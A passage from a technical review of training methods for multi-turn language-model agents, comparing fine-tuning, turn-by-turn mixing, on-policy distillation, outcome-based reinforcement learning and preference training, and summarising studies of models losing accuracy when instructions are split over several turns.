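Under plain fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With turn-by-turn mixing, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. Li, Qiang and colleagues attribute the rise to covariate shift. On this view, the learner kept getting closer to the demonstrator on the demonstrator's histories while getting further from it on its own histories.

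Overfitting is another possible explanation. Plain fine-tuning used a fixed set of 684 successful runs, while mixing collected a new batch of up to 512 runs in each round. If longer fine-tuning repeated the fixed set many times, the learner could have memorised it and become worse on any new history. Overfitting could also explain the scores at larger training budgets, where plain fine-tuning peaked at 20% on a 100-issue subset of SWE-bench Verified and then fell to 19%, while mixing reached 26%. A control that fine-tuned on new demonstrator runs in each round would separate the two explanations.

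### On-policy distillation

Distillation can also use the learner's histories without asking the demonstrator to write anything. In on-policy distillation, as *TurnOPD* (2026) defines it for multi-turn agents, the learner completes a run by itself. The demonstrator then computes the probability it would have given to tokens at each position of the learner's responses. Training lowers the reverse KL divergence at those positions:

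$$
L_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta} \sum_{t} \sum_{k} D_{\text{KL}}\big( \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, y_{t,<k}) \,\|\, \pi_D(\cdot \mid h_t, y_{t,<k}) \big).
$$

Programs often estimate the training signal from the token the learner wrote. *UOPD* (2026) describes the usual signal as the demonstrator's log-probability for that token minus the learner's. Suppose the learner follows "order a" with "blood", and that the learner gave "blood" a probability of 0.9 while the demonstrator gives it 0.3. The signal is $\log(0.3/0.9) = -1.10$, so training makes "blood" less likely. If the learner had instead written "chest", with a probability of 0.05 against the demonstrator's 0.6, the signal would have been +2.48.

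A learner that almost never writes "chest" rarely receives that second signal, because the demonstrator's probabilities are used to evaluate only what the learner did. A DAgger label gives the response the learner should have written, so the learner can learn a response it would not have tried. But the probabilities contain more information about each token than a single written answer does.

Li, Qiang and colleagues sum up the difference by asking who writes the histories, who writes the responses that the learner trains on, and how much each response counts:

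| Method | Who writes the histories | Who writes the targets | Weight of each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Demonstrator | Demonstrator | 1 |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | Both | Demonstrator | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | Learner | Learner | Log-ratio of the two models' probabilities |
| Reinforcement learning | Learner | Learner | Score based on the outcome |

### What each method needs

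The choice of method often depends on access to the demonstrator. On-policy distillation requires the demonstrator's token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide for text they did not write. The two models normally also need the same tokenizer, so that the demonstrator can score the learner's tokens directly. Fine-tuning, hand-overs and turn-by-turn mixing need only the demonstrator's written responses. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses communication between the models to try to extend distillation on long tasks to "black-box" demonstrators, whose probabilities are hidden.

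The methods also differ in how much work they require. In plain fine-tuning, the demonstrator produces the data once, and the developer can reuse it for any learner. The other methods require running the current learner in a working environment, and the data goes out of date as the learner changes. In turn-by-turn mixing, the demonstrator has to write a full response at every turn, even if the program does not execute it. In on-policy distillation, the demonstrator only has to score existing text, which a model can do for all positions in parallel.

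A weak learner hurts on-policy distillation the most. The learner's early runs go wrong after a few turns, and the demonstrator then scores responses in runs that can no longer succeed. Turn-by-turn mixing avoids much of this problem because the demonstrator writes most of the early turns. In the coding experiment, after about 3,000 training samples, mixing resolved 20% of the 100-issue subset, and on-policy distillation resolved 13%.

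Li, Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern outside coding. In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026), they measured the demonstrator's perplexity on the learner's tokens, which rose from turn to turn, and concluded that the demonstrator becomes an unreliable guide on unfamiliar histories. A perfectly reliable demonstrator could produce the same result, because its perplexity also rises when it correctly assigns low probability to the learner's mistakes. The uncertainty of the demonstrator's own predictions would be a better test.

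Their remedy, Guided-OPD, lets the demonstrator write whole turns at first and phases it out over the first 80% of training. The learner trains on the demonstrator's turns with a loss like that of ordinary fine-tuning and on its own turns with reverse KL. The demonstrator was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table gives average success rates on household tasks, science experiments and online shopping.

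| Success rate (%) | 0.6B learner | 1.7B learner | 4B learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6 | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| On-policy distillation | 11.3 | 16.1 | 21.1 |
| Guided-OPD | 15.0 | 19.9 | 25.4 |

Withdrawing the demonstrator's help seems to matter. When the demonstrator kept writing 25%, 50% or 75% of the turns throughout, the 1.7B learner's success rate was 16.1%, 15.6% or 14.8%, no better than without guidance. A learner that always has help gets little practice at finishing alone. The coding agents of Li, Qiang and colleagues might therefore have done even better if $\beta$ had fallen below 0.6.

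The size of the benefit is uncertain, however. When guidance declined along a straight line instead of a cosine curve, the 1.7B learner's success rate fell to 17.0%, which removed most of the gain. The experiment also has no comparison with plain fine-tuning, so it supports adding guidance to on-policy distillation but does not show whether distillation, with or without guidance, beats training on recorded demonstrations.

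Other recent work changes where in a run the demonstrator helps. *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) reverses the hand-over, so that the demonstrator starts the run and the learner finishes it. The demonstrator's part gets one step shorter every five training steps. *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a large disagreement on one token may have no effect on the rest of the run. Its method therefore tests whether guidance at a decision improves what the same learner does afterwards, and concentrates training on the decisions where it does.

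### Tests outside coding

*Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* (2026) gives mixed evidence on whether the coding results also hold for web agents. It compared several ways of using a demonstrator, including random hand-overs like those of Lauffer and colleagues.

| Success rate (%) | WebArena-Infinity | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.8 | 15.2 |
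| Demonstrator runs only | 25.3 | 20.5 |
| Random hand-over | 20.4 | 17.0 |
| Corrections after the run is complete | 31.8 | 26.8 |
| Rollback correction | 35.0 | 24.0 |

Random hand-overs scored 3.5 to 4.9 points lower than plain fine-tuning on the two benchmarks. According to the paper, a random switch wastes corrections because it may come when nothing is wrong or miss the point of failure. Wasted corrections could explain the lack of a gain, but not a loss. The result at least shows that the success of hand-overs in coding depends on details of the task or the data.

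In rollback correction, the learner takes three actions, and the demonstrator either accepts them or identifies the first harmful one. If an action is harmful, the program resets the website to the state just before it, and the demonstrator supplies a single replacement action. The learner then continues. The method needs an environment that the program can rewind, so it can't be used on most live websites or with real patients. It did best on WebArena-Infinity, but corrections made after the run did better on WebArena-Lite. Those corrections took about 27 demonstrator queries per task on WebArena-Infinity and 29 on WebArena-Lite, compared with about 12 on each for rollback.

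Only 14% of the resulting training examples were the demonstrator's corrections. Most of the others were the learner's own actions, which the demonstrator had accepted. This seems to conflict with the finding that a coding model got worse when it trained on its own successful runs, but the results probably differ because the web agent's runs were checked more closely. The unit tests checked only the end of each coding run, whereas the demonstrator reviewed the web agent's actions in groups of three, and a separate check confirmed that the complete runs had succeeded.

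An experiment in hardware verification fits this explanation. In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter learner to write test programs for chip designs. A simulator runs each program and measures its coverage, or how much of the design it exercises. The learner wrote several drafts, the researchers selected mainly the worst, and a 30-billion-parameter demonstrator revised them. The simulator scored each revision, and only those that raised coverage became training targets.

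With the same number of simulator calls and training examples, the demonstrator's revisions of the learner's drafts were better training data than its revisions of its own drafts. The learner's pass rate rose from 28.4% to 60.2% after training on the demonstrator's work alone, and to 67.0% after training on corrections of the learner's drafts, compared with 63.9% for the demonstrator itself. In a final stage, the learner trained on its own successful revisions and reached 69.2%. The task is a limited test of covariate shift over long interactions, though, because the model sees only its latest draft and the simulator's report at each step.

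Zhang, Yu and colleagues also found that training on each stage's data in turn worked better than pooling all the data, as DAgger does. They attribute this to old examples diluting the newer ones, which better match the mistakes the learner still makes. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) still trains agents that operate graphical interfaces on a mix of complete expert runs and successful continuations from states the learner reaches. The learner reaches these states by acting for varying numbers of steps.

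## Conversations shaped by the model's own earlier replies

People who chat with a model often explain what they want over several messages, and the model usually replies to each one before it has the whole request. Its early replies stay in the history. Unlike a coding agent's mistake, which may also change files, a chat model's mistake often changes only the text that the model reads next, so researchers can delete or replace an earlier reply and measure the effect.

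### Splitting an instruction over several turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) took tasks that models handle well in one message and revealed them piece by piece. In one maths problem, Jay builds 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then mentions Jay's sister, his speed, his target and finally the melting. A model that answers before the last message will probably give three hours, but the correct answer with melting is five.

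The researchers split about 600 instructions from six kinds of task and tested 15 models, with ten runs per instruction. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best. The tested model got no warning that information would arrive gradually. As a control, the researchers also joined the pieces into a list and sent them in one message. GPT-4.1's scores, out of 100, show the pattern:

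| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Splitting an instruction over several turns lowered scores by an average of 39% of their original value across all models and tasks. Putting the same pieces in one message lowered them by only 5%, so the rewording explains little of the drop. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about the same share of their scores as Llama-3.1-8B.

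The scoring mostly favours the split conversations, because the model can attempt an answer at every turn and its best attempt counts. But the conversation ends after the model responds to the last piece, so if that response is another question, it goes unanswered.

Newer models have the same problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, published in February 2026, Laban's team repeated the tests on them and found a 33% drop in accuracy. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python tasks. The Decoder describes the 33% figure as a comparison with the joined pieces. Measured that way, the original drop was about 36%, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The retest also predates the strongest models of late 2026.

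### Lower ability or less consistency

Laban and colleagues divide the drop into two parts. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on an instruction, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. They conclude that the drop comes mainly from lower consistency rather than lower ability.

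The metric exaggerates this contrast. On the four of six tasks that are pass or fail, a model gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100 whether it succeeds in eight of ten runs or two. A large fall in the success rate can therefore appear entirely as unreliability. The result does show that models often still solve the split task in some runs, so training could make good replies more frequent without teaching a new skill.

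Lowering randomness does not solve the problem. Unreliability was still about 30 points when the model and the simulated user both ran at temperature 0, where each picks its most probable tokens. Telling the model in advance that the user might give incomplete information improved scores by only about 1%.

In a smaller experiment, Laban and colleagues divided each of 31 instructions into one to eight pieces. With two pieces, GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 to 49 points. They conclude that the number of pieces matters little once there are at least two, but with eight pieces GPT-4o's unreliability was 71. They note that these instructions were unusually complex, which may explain why unreliability rose so much with only two pieces.

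### An early guess that stays in the history

The suspected mechanism starts when the model answers too early and fills in missing details with assumptions, which then become part of the history. When the user adds a requirement, the model revises the old answer instead of starting again. In the snowball problem, it might adjust "three hours" to account for the melting when it should recalculate the hourly rate. Laban and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on earlier attempts, produced increasingly bloated answers, and gave too much weight to the first and last turns. They also found that long replies tended to introduce more assumptions.

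One of their experiments supports this explanation. After a split conversation, the user sent a final message that listed every piece again and told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong. GPT-4o then scored 76.6 on four of the tasks, compared with 90.9 when a new conversation began with the same list. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5, compared with 84.4. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation must have caused most of the difference.

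Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the model's own earlier replies in *MAIGO*. They recorded conversations in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received an instruction split across several messages, deleted all its earlier replies, and had it write the final response again from the user's messages alone. Accuracy rose from 16.8% to 54.5% on tool calls and from 60.2% to 78.0% on maths, closing more than half of the gap to the model's accuracy with the full instruction. The gains on database queries and Python functions were only about five points, and the Python gain was not statistically significant. Much of the difficulty on those tasks must come from something else, such as combining requirements from several messages.

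### Errors planted in the history

Researchers can also add mistakes instead of removing them. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted uncorrected wrong answers into conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as the model's earlier reply or as the user's suggestion. Performance fell by 38% on spatial maths problems and 40% on coding problems. In a separate test on open models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes grew from one to five.

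When the history contained one valid solution to a coding problem, models also tended to repeat its approach, even though others would have worked. Failure to notice mistakes therefore does not fully explain the effect.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied planted errors over much longer interactions. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At each turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

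Here the error rate rose as the task went on, whereas the toy calculations of error growth in an earlier section held it constant. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

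Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Scale largely solved the problem of length but did not remove self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they got worse when the history contained errors.

The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes a counter that models kept correctly over many turns, where each step only required adding one rather than looking up a number and doing a two-digit addition.

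Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. They also suggest that the chat template, which deletes earlier reasoning, may help the model handle each turn independently. Removing old turns from the history also reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation.

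However, the two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly in split conversations as the other models. This may be because the tasks differ. In the running-total task, the model has all the information it needs at every turn and can redo the calculation. In a split conversation, it has to determine whether it has enough information to answer, and it can easily confuse its earlier assumptions with the user's requirements. The reasoning models' replies were also 33% longer on average, so they could contain more assumptions.

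### How much to blame on the fine-tuning loss

None of these experiments isolates the effect of supervised fine-tuning, because the chat models had also gone through pretraining and, in most cases, training on preferences or rewards. Each stage could have contributed to the results.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text in the way it has been going, so Sinha and colleagues suspect that next-token prediction in general is the cause. Fine-tuning on dialogues whose earlier replies are nearly always right could strengthen this habit, because the model may learn to rely on its own guesses as it does on the demonstrator's replies, which resembles self-delusion.

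Reinforcement learning can encourage models to guess early. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* that rewarding only correct answers gives a model no incentive to wait. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B with such rewards on split conversations, it kept more of its accuracy, but the share of questions it recognised as unanswerable, among those that lacked the necessary information, fell from 23.0% to 17.4%.

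Ordinary fine-tuning did little to fix the problem in two studies. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on split instructions from 52.8% to 53.0%. Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on responses by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on split instructions was 62.6% of its accuracy with the pieces in one message. After training, the ratio was 62.7%. Gemini's own ratio was only 56.6%, so it was a poor source of examples for this skill.

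These results show that the chosen fine-tuning data didn't fix the problem. They don't show that the loss causes it, or that training with this loss could never fix it. A more direct test would fine-tune a model on dialogues where an earlier reply contains a mistake and the target response recovers from it, with the mistake excluded from the loss. Nam and colleagues did something similar with reinforcement learning. Models trained with planted errors in their histories performed 43% to 60% better on faulty histories than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The choice of histories therefore matters even when training rewards correct answers.

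### MAIGO: training against a cleaned history

MAIGO, the method that Zheng and colleagues developed, turns the deletion experiment into a training signal. It is a form of on-policy distillation that needs no stronger demonstrator. The reference is a slowly updated copy of the model itself that sees a cleaner history:

1. The model goes through a split conversation and writes every reply.
2. The program picks one reply from before the final turn. It computes how probable the model and the reference find each possible token at every position in that reply. The model sees the full history, but the reference sees only the user's messages.
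3. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the reference's.
4. On the final turn, the reference also sees the complete original instruction, and training again moves the model towards it.

Let $h_t$ be the ordinary history and $\bar h_t = (u_1, \dots, u_t)$ the user's messages alone. For a reply $y_t$ with $|y_t|$ tokens, the loss on a middle turn is

$$
L_{\text{mid}} = \frac{w_t}{|y_t|} \sum_k D_{\text{JS}}\big( \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid \bar h_t, y_{t,<k}),\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, y_{t,<k}) \big),
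$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. The final turn uses reverse KL instead.

The weight $w_t$ is smaller when the model and the reference disagree strongly about the tokens in the reply, because Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversation has drifted too far for the reference to be a reliable guide. Strong disagreement could also mean that the old replies did a lot of damage, which would be a reason to train harder on that turn. Their results support the lower weights, since equal weights reduced average accuracy by 3.4 points.

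About one in five updates uses the complete instruction in a single message, to keep the model from getting worse at ordinary prompts. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GRPO here rewards correct answers, and RLSTA is a variant that uses the model's behaviour on the full instruction as an anchor.

| Accuracy (%) | Maths, split | Tool calls, split | Database, split | Python, split | Average, split | Average, full instruction |
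|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.5 | 17.8 | 42.2 | 80.6 | 52.8 | 79.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1 | 18.2 | 44.1 | 77.7 | 53.0 | 77.5 |
| GRPO | 73.2 | 21.5 | 42.5 | 83.5 | 55.2 | 79.0 |
| RLSTA | 77.0 | 24.5 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 57.6 | 79.4 |
| MAIGO | 82.5 | 46.8 | 50.0 | 85.2 | 66.1 | 78.6 |

MAIGO closed about half of the average gap between split and full instructions. Its largest gain was on tool calls, where deleting the old replies had also helped most. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by a similar amount, from 50.7% to 66.1%. These comparisons used a separate set of added parameters for each task. A single set trained on all four tasks reached 68.3%, but it used more training data.

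Without the loss on middle turns, MAIGO's average accuracy on split instructions fell by 4.5 points, to 61.6%, which was still 8.8 points above the untrained model. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning to give a good final answer despite a bad history, and a smaller part from writing better replies in the middle turns.

The middle-turn loss is also limited because it teaches the model to ignore its previous guess, but not necessarily to stop guessing too early. The reference is not given the model's old guesses, but it is nearly the same model and may also guess too early from the user's messages alone.

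### Leaving out the most certain tokens

Jiang and Huang (2026), in *SMOPD*, tried to improve this kind of training by leaving the 20% of tokens with the lowest entropy in each middle reply out of the loss. These are the tokens where the model's predictions were most certain. Many are routine words or formatting, so the remaining loss may concentrate on real decisions.

The gains on split instructions were 2.5, 1.5 and 1.0 percentage points for Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The test had only 200 maths problems, so one point is two problems. Two runs with identical settings differed by 2.5 points, as much as the largest gain. The best evidence is an average gain of 1.7 points over three repeated runs of the 4-billion-parameter model. Jiang and Huang did not compare their rule with leaving out random tokens, so the study does not establish that certainty is the right criterion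 for choosing which tokens to leave out.

They also tested using the final answer to decide how much to learn from each conversation. They gave middle turns more weight if the final answer was wrong and less if it was right. Accuracy fell by 4.0 points in a single run of the smallest model. A wrong final answer does not identify which reply caused it, and this rule adjusted every middle turn in the conversation equally.

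### Rewarding a model for waiting

Li, Chen and colleagues try to keep the model from answering before it has enough information. In 90% of their multi-turn training conversations, the user eventually reveals every piece of the instructions, and the model gets a reward for a correct final answer. In the other 10%, the user withholds some pieces, and the model gets a reward for writing "Abstain". Training starts with complete instructions and splits them into more pieces as the model improves.

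When instructions were split across messages, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 62.6% to 75.1% of its accuracy when it received them in one message. It also recognised 73.4% of unanswerable questions, up from 33.5%. Training covered only maths and code, but accuracy on split database queries also rose, from 46.1% to 63.2%, which suggests that the model learned something general about incomplete requests. These results can't be compared directly with MAIGO's because the studies used different test sets and reference scores.

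The balance between the two rewards is delicate, because abstaining is much easier to learn than solving the task. For Qwen3-1.7B, the table shows what happened as the share of unanswerable training conversations grew:

| Unanswerable conversations in training | Accuracy on split instructions, relative to one message (%) | Unanswerable questions recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8 | 23.0 |
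| None | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10% | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 50% | 27.4 | 92.8 |

At 50%, the model abstained so often that it solved far fewer tasks than before training. Even at the best setting, the reward only teaches the model to say that it can't answer yet. In these conversations, the user reveals the next piece anyway, but a real user may not know what is missing, and the model would then have to ask a useful question.

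## Training on the outcome of a whole trajectory

"Training on whole trajectories" often means only that each training example contains a complete recorded interaction, which is ordinary imitation over a longer text. For example, *TriPhysBench* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model on complete solutions to physics problems about videos, including the reasoning, the tool calls and the tools' results. The phrase can also mean that the model carries out an interaction itself, a program or a judge scores the finished result, and training makes high-scoring interactions more probable.

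Imitation loss and the outcome score can rank models differently. In the earlier example of the patient with headaches, model B had the lower imitation loss but rarely asked the question that revealed the cause. If the score is 1 for finding the cause and 0 otherwise, model A averages 0.9 and model B averages 0.1.

### The expected reward and its gradient

Let $R(\tau)$ be the score, or reward, of a finished trajectory $\tau$. The objective is the average reward of the trajectories that the model produces:

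$$
J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_\theta}[R(\tau)].
$$

Qiu and colleagues write a more general version for their diagnosis task, in which each turn can have its own reward and later rewards can count for less. In practice, their reward depends on the finished consultation.

Training needs the gradient of $J$, which follows in three steps:

$$
\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_\theta}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)\Big].
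$$

The second step uses the identity $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$. The third uses the earlier factorisation of a trajectory, and the terms for the environment's messages drop out of the gradient. The training program can therefore follow this "policy gradient" by running the interaction and scoring it, without a formula for how patients or websites behave.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares this gradient with that of supervised fine-tuning, where the response comes from the demonstrator and always has a weight of 1.

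Suppose, as in an earlier example, that doctors always order an X-ray for a certain complaint and diagnose it correctly 70% of the time. A CT scan would raise that to 90%. A model that orders the scan with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $0.7 + 0.2p$. Imitating the doctors drives $p$ to 0, although the outcome objective is highest at $p = 1$.

Training on outcomes can pick this up only if the model orders some scans. If a single parameter controls $p$ through the usual logistic function, the gradient is $0.2\,p(1-p)$. That is 0.05 when $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0002 when $p = 0.001$, so training on outcomes very slowly changes the probability of responses that the model almost never produces. This is one reason developers usually fine-tune on demonstrations first.

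### One score for many decisions

Raw rewards give a noisy signal, because a success on an easy case counts as much as one on a hard case. Policy-gradient methods therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward on the same task. The result is called the advantage, and it is positive when a run does better than usual and negative when it does worse. Subtracting a constant baseline does not change the average gradient, because the average of $\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)$ over the model's own trajectories is zero.

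GRPO, the algorithm that Qiu and colleagues used, gets its baseline from several runs at the same task:

$$
A_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{\sigma},
$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of five runs end in the right diagnosis, each successful run has an advantage of 1.22 and each failed run one of −0.82.

GRPO applies this number to every token the model wrote in the run. Suppose a successful consultation contains a necessary blood test, a pointless liver test and the right diagnosis. All three responses get a weight of 1.22, so this run makes the pointless test more likely. Over many runs the error averages out, because pointless tests appear in failures about as often as in successes. But it takes more runs to tell which responses mattered when more of them share one score. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

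A group gives no signal if all its runs succeed or all fail, because every advantage is then zero. With five runs and a success rate of $p$, the chance of this is $p^5 + (1-p)^5$, which is 6% at a success rate of one half, 59% at 90% and 77% at 5%. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents with yes-or-no rewards and found that such groups made up 39% of the total for a model with 8 billion parameters and 31% for one with 14 billion.

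### A common form for the methods

Li, Qiang and colleagues base their comparison of imitation, distillation and reinforcement learning on a common formula for each update:

$$
\theta_{i+1} = \arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{h \sim p_h,\ y \sim p_y(\cdot \mid h)}\big[w(h, y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid h)\big] - \lambda\,\Omega_i(\theta).
$$

Here $p_h$ and $p_y$ are the sources of the histories and responses, and $w$ is the weight on each response. The optional term $\Omega_i$ penalises large changes to the policy. The histories, responses and weights are fixed during an update, so every method in this family amounts to a round of weighted supervised fine-tuning.

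In reinforcement learning, the weighted loss has the same gradient as $J$ only while the model still behaves like the version that produced the runs, so the program has to keep collecting new runs.

Success filtering also fits the form, as Li, Qiang and colleagues point out, and so does training on preferences between trajectories:

| Method | Who writes the histories and responses | Weight |
|---|---|---|
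| Fine-tuning on a demonstrator's successes | Demonstrator | 1 for a success, 0 for a failure |
| Fine-tuning on the learner's own successes | An earlier version of the learner | 1 for a success, 0 for a failure |
| Trajectory preferences | Usually an earlier version of the learner | Positive for the better run of a pair, negative for the worse |
| Reinforcement learning | The current learner | The advantage |

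### Fine-tuning on successful runs

Filtering uses the outcome in the simplest way. The program discards failed trajectories and applies the ordinary loss to the rest. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes this as reward-weighted imitation:

$$
J_{\text{filter}}(\theta) = \sum_{\tau:\,R(\tau) > 0} \mu(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\log P_\theta(\tau),
$$

where $\mu$ is now the distribution that produced the trajectories. It may belong to a person, a stronger model or the learner itself.

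This objective is related to expected reward, but it is not the same. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg, shows that it is a lower bound. The proof rewrites the expected reward as an average over the recorded trajectories, then applies the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$ to the probability ratio:

$$
J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\frac{P_\theta(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\big[R(\tau)\,\log P_\theta(\tau)\big] + \text{constant}.
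$$

The two sides are equal when the learner behaves exactly like the source of the data. They separate as it moves away.

Suppose that of 100 recorded doctors, half order the X-ray and half order the CT scan. The filter keeps 35 cases with an X-ray and 45 with a scan. A model fitted to these 80 cases orders the scan 56% of the time and diagnoses 81% of patients correctly, compared with 80% for the doctors. Always ordering the scan would give 90%. But the lower bound for that policy is minus infinity, because the policy gives the 35 successful X-ray cases a probability of zero.

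Repeating the filtering and fitting closes the gap slowly. If the fitted model treats new patients and the program filters and fits again, the odds of a scan rise by a factor of 9/7 each round, and the model orders one more than 90% of the time after nine rounds. Methods such as STaR and ReST similarly train a model on its own filtered output. If the doctors had never ordered a scan, the filter would have had no scans to keep, and a model that fitted the data exactly would never order one.

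*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* attributes the stability of filtered fine-tuning to leaving out failed trajectories. If they had negative weights, training could always improve the objective by making them less probable, because the logarithm has no lower limit. However, leaving them out also discards any good decisions they contain, and bad decisions in successful runs still count fully, as they did for Lauffer and colleagues' coding agents.

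### Preferring one trajectory to another

Preference training uses the failed trajectories too. ETO, which Sun and colleagues describe briefly, pairs an agent's successful trajectories with its failed ones. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, use a similar approach for a research agent that answers obscure questions by searching the web over many steps. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 filtered demonstrations and had it attempt each task several times. A judge model scored the attempts on logical consistency, factual correctness and overall quality. The researchers paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, dropped pairs with equal scores, and kept about 21,000 pairs.

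They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let $\Delta_\theta(\tau)$ be the log-probability of a trajectory under the current model minus its log-probability under the fine-tuned model, which stays frozen as a reference. For a better trajectory $\tau^+$ and a worse one $\tau^-$, the loss is

$$
L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(\tau^+) - \Delta_\theta(\tau^-)]\big)\Big],
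$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The probabilities of the environment's messages are the same under both models, so they cancel inside each $\Delta$.

Differentiating puts this in the common form. The better trajectory has weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ and the worse one has weight $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two $\Delta$ values. With $\beta = 0.1$, the size of the weight starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.012 when the difference reaches 20. The push against a failed trajectory therefore fades as the model learns the preference, whereas with a fixed negative weight it would not.

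DPO needs no environment once the preference pairs exist. But the pairs come from the fine-tuned model, and DPO training changes how that model behaves. The pairs don't cover the histories that the new behavior leads to, so covariate shift returns in a milder form.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STeCa*, compared several of these methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using two sets of simulated household tasks:

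| Training | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 62.5 |
| Fine-tuning on successful runs (RFT) | 63.2 |
| Preferences between successful and failed runs (ETO) | 66.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on the outcome (PPO) | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with step rewards (Step-PPO) | 65.1 |

Filtering added less than a point and preference training added about four, which fits the analysis of how each method handles failures. The average for plain fine-tuning used here is the mean of its four test scores, whereas the paper prints 63.3.

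PPO, an older policy-gradient algorithm, reached only 22% on the familiar tasks in ALFWorld, one of the two sets, but this is weak evidence about outcome training in general. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTTG*, applied GRPO to the newer Qwen3-4B and raised its success on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 31% with prompting alone to 81%. Both runs used outcome rewards, so the starting model and the details of the algorithm must matter a great deal.

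### Learning to diagnose in a simulator

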